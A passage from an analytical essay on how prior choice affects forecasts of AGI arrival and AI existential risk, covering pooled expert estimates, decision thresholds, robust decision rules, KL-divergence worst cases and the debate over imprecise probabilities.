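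A geometric mean of people's overall estimates is therefore defensible, but Bates applied it to artificial combinations of their answers. Anyone who pools estimates of catastrophe should report the pooling rule, and preferably the separate estimates too, because the rule changes the reviewers' pooled estimate by a factor of about eight.

### Estimates from 2026

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to Fortune (2026). Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about future systems that improve themselves. Carlsmith's later figure was also above 10%, but Hubinger's claim is much stronger because it covers about ten years instead of the period to 2070 and requires everyone to die. Carlsmith's catastrophe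 could leave people alive but powerless.

Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public will take a number such as 10% for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. That is a good reason not to treat the number as a measurement. But avoiding numbers would not remove the prior, and a phrase such as "a serious risk" could mean 1% to one person and 50% to another.

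A larger set of answers comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which gave language models a question that 1,321 AI researchers had already answered. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so pooling the answers by mean instead of median more than triples the result. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

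The models' estimates averaged 10.2%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence about the risk itself because the hundreds of models are not independent forecasters. They learned from overlapping text, which probably includes many published estimates. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one priced at $16.

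### Which estimates are posteriors

None of these estimates of existential catastrophe is a posterior in the strict sense, because none has both a stated prior and a stated likelihood for some data. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, finds no standard method for calculating such probabilities and calls each one a subjective assessment.

Carlsmith's six probabilities already include his reading of the evidence. They also include two general reasons for doubt: such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and he mostly talks to people who share his concerns. He says he incorporated these only hazily, so a reader cannot replace them with a different prior. Davidson's report, which Carlsmith cites, calculates a posterior for the arrival of AGI, but Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise is his own judgment, based on several investigations and expert opinion.

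The superforecasters' numbers, the survey answers and Hubinger's estimate are also judgments. Bates and the Analytica model apply an equation to judgments, in the same way as a simulation of AI progress that nobody has updated on data.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) comes closer to a posterior, but for a narrower kind of harm. It uses Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities through conditional probabilities. Its ransomware model uses AI systems' scores on two hacking benchmarks, BountyBench and Cybench, to update the estimated risk from attackers who use AI. Experts supply the probability that an attacker succeeds at each stage, given success at the stage before, so much of the result still depends on judgment, but the model shows where the data enter.

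*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends the same general approach, with expert opinion as the prior and results from tests of AI systems as the data. For Carlsmith's argument, the prior could be his 40% for the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is twice as likely if this premise is false as if it is true. The odds of the premise would halve, and its probability would fall to 25%. If the result did not change the probabilities of the other premises, the product would fall from 5.1% to 3.2%. The factor of two would also be a judgment, but people could dispute it separately from the 40%.

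## When dependence on the prior changes a decision

A wide range of forecasts affects what someone should do only if different forecasts in the range favour different actions.

In the earlier illustration for the start of 2027, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16%, 35% or 54%, for first-trial probabilities of 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100. Those figures assume that everything known about current AI systems favours AGI by that date by 20 to 1. Suppose a government agency can spend $4 billion now on preparations that would prevent $40 billion of losses if AGI arrives by then, and would achieve nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if

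**probability of AGI > cost / loss prevented = 4/40 = 10%**

All three forecasts are above 10%, so the agency should prepare, and it has no need to settle which prior is right.

If the same preparations would prevent only $10 billion of losses, the threshold rises to 40%, which is inside the range. Preparing is then the better choice under the 1/100 prior, but waiting is better under the other two.

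### Costs and values set the threshold

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, or $10 million per life. Annual GDP per person is less than $100,000, so spending 1% of GDP a year for 20 years would cost each person less than $20,000, ignoring growth and discounting. At Jones's valuation, this spending is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.2 percentage points.

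If the spending would remove a tenth of the risk from AI, the threshold is a total risk of 2%. That threshold splits the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report in half, if their estimates of catastrophe are treated as risks of death. If the spending would remove half of the risk, the threshold is 0.4%, so people who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 50% should both support the spending. In Jones's own model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even with no value placed on future generations.

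Different values can move the threshold much further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only benefits and harms to people who already exist, most of whom will die within decades without superintelligence but might live far longer with it. According to Häggström's *full speed ahead*, the best choice in some versions of the model is to launch immediately even if the chance of doom is 95%. Someone who accepted those versions could ignore the difference between a 5% and a 50% risk. That difference might change the decision for someone who also counted future generations, because their threshold would be much lower.

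### Choosing when the priors disagree

With a threshold of 40%, the agency needs a rule for choosing when it has several priors. The table shows four rules applied to the agency's decision. Losses are in billions of dollars and include the cost of preparing.

| Rule | Wait | Prepare | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the priors: expected loss | 3.6 | 4.0 | Wait |
| Best worst case: highest expected loss | 5.4 | 4.0 | Prepare |
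| Minimise regret: largest regret | 1.4 | 2.4 | Wait |
| Keep every action that some prior supports | Best under 1/1000 and 1/300 | Best under 1/100 | Either |

*Averaging* gives each prior a weight and updates the weights on the evidence, as a hyperprior does. Equal starting weights stay nearly equal, because the 70 years without AGI favour the 1/1000 prior and the evidence about current systems favours the 1/100 prior. The combined forecast is 36%, so the agency waits. But someone who started with 60% on the 1/100 prior, and 30% and 10% on the other two, would get 45% and prepare.

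*The best worst case* chooses the action with the smallest expected loss under its least favourable prior. Waiting could have an expected loss of $5.4 billion, while preparing always costs $4 billion, so under this rule the agency should prepare. The rule is less extreme than Abraham Wald's 1950 minimax rule, which ignores probabilities and assumes the worst outcome. Under Wald's rule, the agency should prepare even if every prior gave AGI a 1% chance. Watson and Holmes reject Wald's rule because it treats every situation with extreme pessimism.

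*Regret* is how much more an action is expected to lose than the best action under the same prior. Waiting has a regret of $1.4 billion under the 1/100 prior, and preparing has a regret of $2.4 billion under the 1/1000 prior. Minimizing the largest regret therefore leads to waiting, whereas the best-worst-case rule leads to preparing with the same forecasts and costs.

Minimizing the largest regret also has an odd weakness, because adding a plan that the agency rejects can change its choice between the other two. Suppose a third plan would lose $6 billion if AGI did not arrive by the end of 2036 and nothing if it did. The agency would reject this plan, whose largest regret is $3.5 billion. But the plan does so well under the 1/100 prior that it raises the largest regret from waiting to $2.7 billion, and the agency should now prepare instead of waiting.

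*Keeping every supported action* leaves the agency free to do either. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, points out that fewer actions are acceptable under this rule as beliefs become more definite. The best-worst-case rule usually picks a single action even in complete ignorance. In Troffaes's example, a coin has a chance of heads between 28% and 70%, and the best-worst-case rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. No probability in that range makes this bet the best one available, so the rule that keeps supported actions excludes it.

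None of these rules is clearly right for every decision. The best-worst-case rule makes most sense when a bad outcome would be irreversible and caution has few downsides. If caution also has serious downsides, minimizing regret or averaging with published weights seems more reasonable.

### The worst case near one posterior

The agency compared three priors. Watson and Holmes start from a single posterior and consider every distribution within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. They find the one that gives an action its highest expected loss. It has a simple form:

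**worst case ∝ posterior × e^(λ × loss)**

The formula makes high-loss outcomes more probable. The number λ starts at zero and increases until the divergence reaches the chosen limit, C, called the radius. An analyst with draws from a posterior can reweight them as in power-scaling, but with weights of e^(λ × loss).

For a yes-or-no event with probability p, where the loss occurs only if the event does, the formula multiplies the odds of the event by a constant. The highest probability q within the radius satisfies

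**q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = C**

Divergences calculated with natural logarithms are measured in nats. For p = 5% and q = 17%, the left side is 0.17 × ln(3.4) + 0.83 × ln(0.874) = 0.208 − 0.112 = 0.096. A 5% probability can therefore rise to about 17%, roughly quadrupling its odds, within a limit of 0.1 nats.

| Radius in nats | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
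| 0.01 | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 38% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% |

The lowest probability reaches zero quickly because ruling out a 5% event takes a divergence of only 0.05 nats.

When two actions both have uncertain losses, comparing their separate worst cases can mislead, because the two may come from different distributions. Watson and Holmes therefore also apply the method to the difference between the losses.

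Small changes to a model can also change which action is best without mattering much. Watson and Holmes applied their method to schedules for breast cancer screening. The best schedule began at age 59 and repeated every 15 months, but a very small change to the model made a different schedule best. The expected losses of similar schedules hardly differed, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference. Watson and Holmes distinguish decision robustness, where the best action stays the same, from loss robustness, where its expected loss stays about the same.

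A worst case can also be unrepresentative. In Watson and Holmes's example about funding a vaccine, keeping the existing treatment had a slightly lower expected loss but a greater spread of losses. Allowing changes to the model within a tiny radius was enough to make the worst-case comparison favour the vaccine. When they instead changed the model at random in all directions, the existing treatment still came out best more often than the vaccine.

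### How large should the radius be?

Watson and Holmes call this an open problem. One suggestion is to stop enlarging the radius before 1% of the draws carry 99% of the weight. Another, from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, is to include models that one could not reliably distinguish from the original with the available data. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (2024) makes the radius large enough to include the true distribution, and approximates that size from observed samples. The last two methods work best when similar outcomes recur, and offer little help with an event that has no past cases, such as the arrival of AGI.

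The agency can avoid choosing a radius by calculating the smallest one that would change its decision. Moving the forecast from 35% up to the 40% threshold takes only 0.005 nats, the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time. Moving it down to the 10% threshold takes 0.17 nats, the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 77% of the time. The decision to wait under the 40% threshold is therefore fragile, while the decision to prepare under the 10% threshold is much more secure.

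Very large losses cause a further problem. If an analyst applies epsilon-contamination to the forecast itself, the highest expected loss is

(1 − ε) × original expected loss + ε × largest possible loss

If losses have no upper limit, the worst-case expected loss is infinite, and a rule that ranks actions by it cannot compare them. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, use data to find a bounded region that contains most of the probability. They allow arbitrary changes only inside that region and put a separate limit on the rest. Their tests included stock control and house prices, where past data show the usual range of outcomes. For an AI catastrophe, the analyst would have to choose the limit by judgment, and that choice could determine which action the rule recommends.

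### Errors that learning does not remove

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure separately how much the expected cost rises when the posterior is wrong and when the likelihood is wrong. If θ is the unknown parameter, and small changes are measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence or a similar measure, the two sensitivities are proportional to:

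- posterior sensitivity: the standard deviation, over the posterior, of the expected cost given θ;
- likelihood sensitivity: the average, over the posterior, of the standard deviation of the cost given θ.

More data narrow the posterior, so the decision's sensitivity to it shrinks to zero as the forecaster learns θ. Sensitivity to the model usually remains, because the model can be wrong about what happens even when θ is known. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. Learning this relationship removes the sensitivity to the posterior, but demand could still vary around its average differently than assumed.

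In the AGI model, θ is the yearly chance of AGI. Without evidence about current systems, the 1/300 prior gave a 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Changing the posterior on θ by 0.01 nats can raise that chance by roughly 0.4 percentage points. Changing the likelihood by the same amount, so that θ no longer determines the chance of AGI within ten years, can raise it by roughly 2 points. Robin Hanson's objection to a constant yearly chance concerns an error in the likelihood, which a forecaster who varied only the prior on θ would miss.

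### Does a rational forecaster have only one prior?

On the orthodox Bayesian view, a coherent agent has one prior and takes the action with the highest expected value, so no further rule is needed. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends this view with two bets on the same claim. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B swaps these payoffs, so taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5.

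Suppose someone's probability for the claim is the interval from 10% to 80%. The expected gain then runs from −$5 to $12.50 for A and from −$7.50 to $10 for B. If this person considers the bets one at a time and chooses the option with the best worst case, they refuse both and miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Elga argues that no perfectly rational agent would do this. The person could avoid the problem by using the midpoint, 45%, but they would then bet as if they had a single probability, which removes the reason for having an interval.

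A person who looks ahead also avoids refusing both bets, at least under the best-worst-case rule. They can guarantee $5 by accepting A and then B, so accepting A is better than refusing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that Elga acknowledged in an erratum that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets.

Peter Walley, whose 1991 book developed the theory of imprecise probability, gave the main argument for using a set of probabilities. He held that when there is little evidence about a claim, beliefs about it should be indeterminate, and a single number would imply information that nobody has. A set can also distinguish between the two coins in Joseph Halpern's objection by giving exactly 50% for the fair coin and a wide range for the coin of unknown bias.

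Choosing the option with the best worst case can lead to different decisions than using a single prior. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. No single prior fits both preferences, but the best-worst-case rule does. Orthodox Bayesians can reply that these preferences are a mistake.

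Forecasters can publish a range without settling this dispute. Elga's argument concerns one perfectly rational agent, and he allows that different people might reasonably hold different precise priors on the same evidence. A published forecast has many readers, so a range is useful even if each of them should have only one prior.

### Can a large enough class support any answer?

If a set of priors includes every probability from 0% to 100%, the posterior probabilities also run from 0% to 100% after any ordinary evidence. Walley accepted this and regarded such a set as a trivial model of complete ignorance. Evidence can narrow the range if the set is even slightly smaller. For example, if the prior probabilities run from 1% to 99%, evidence that favours a claim by 20 to 1 raises the lower end to 17%.

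Every prior in a class therefore needs a defence, just as a single prior does. One proposal is to remove priors from the class if they made the observed evidence extremely improbable, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the details still need work. Wang and colleagues develop tests for whether a whole class conflicts with the data.

A forecaster can also work backwards from the decision to the prior that would change it. In the agency's first case, the forecast falls below 10% only if the first-trial probability is below about 1/1730. That is below Davidson's preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, although he considered only values below 1/3000 hard to defend. In the second case, the forecast reaches 40% at about 1/230, which is close to his central value of about 1/300. Reversing the first decision therefore requires a much more unusual prior than reversing the second.

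The same calculation can be done for the strength of the evidence. With the 1/300 prior, the forecast reaches 40% if the evidence about current systems favours AGI by 25 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, and nobody can estimate that ratio precisely enough to distinguish the two.

### What a forecaster should publish

The last row of the table shows the effect of weakening the prior or the evidence by halving its power. Watson and Holmes also suggest removing the prior by weighting each draw by one over its prior density. In the agency's example, this leaves Laplace's uniform prior, and the forecast rises to 74%. The weights are too uneven for reliable reweighting here, so a forecaster without an exact formula should refit the model.

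| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Base prior | First-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, yearly trials from 1956 |
| Class | First-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100 |
| Target quantity | Probability of AGI by the end of 2036, using Davidson's definition |
| Range | 16% to 54%, with a base forecast of 35% and a decision threshold of 40% |
| Distance measure | Kullback–Leibler divergence; 0.005 nats from the base forecast to the threshold |
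| Result of weakening prior and data | Prior at half power: 48%; evidence about current systems at half power: 11% |
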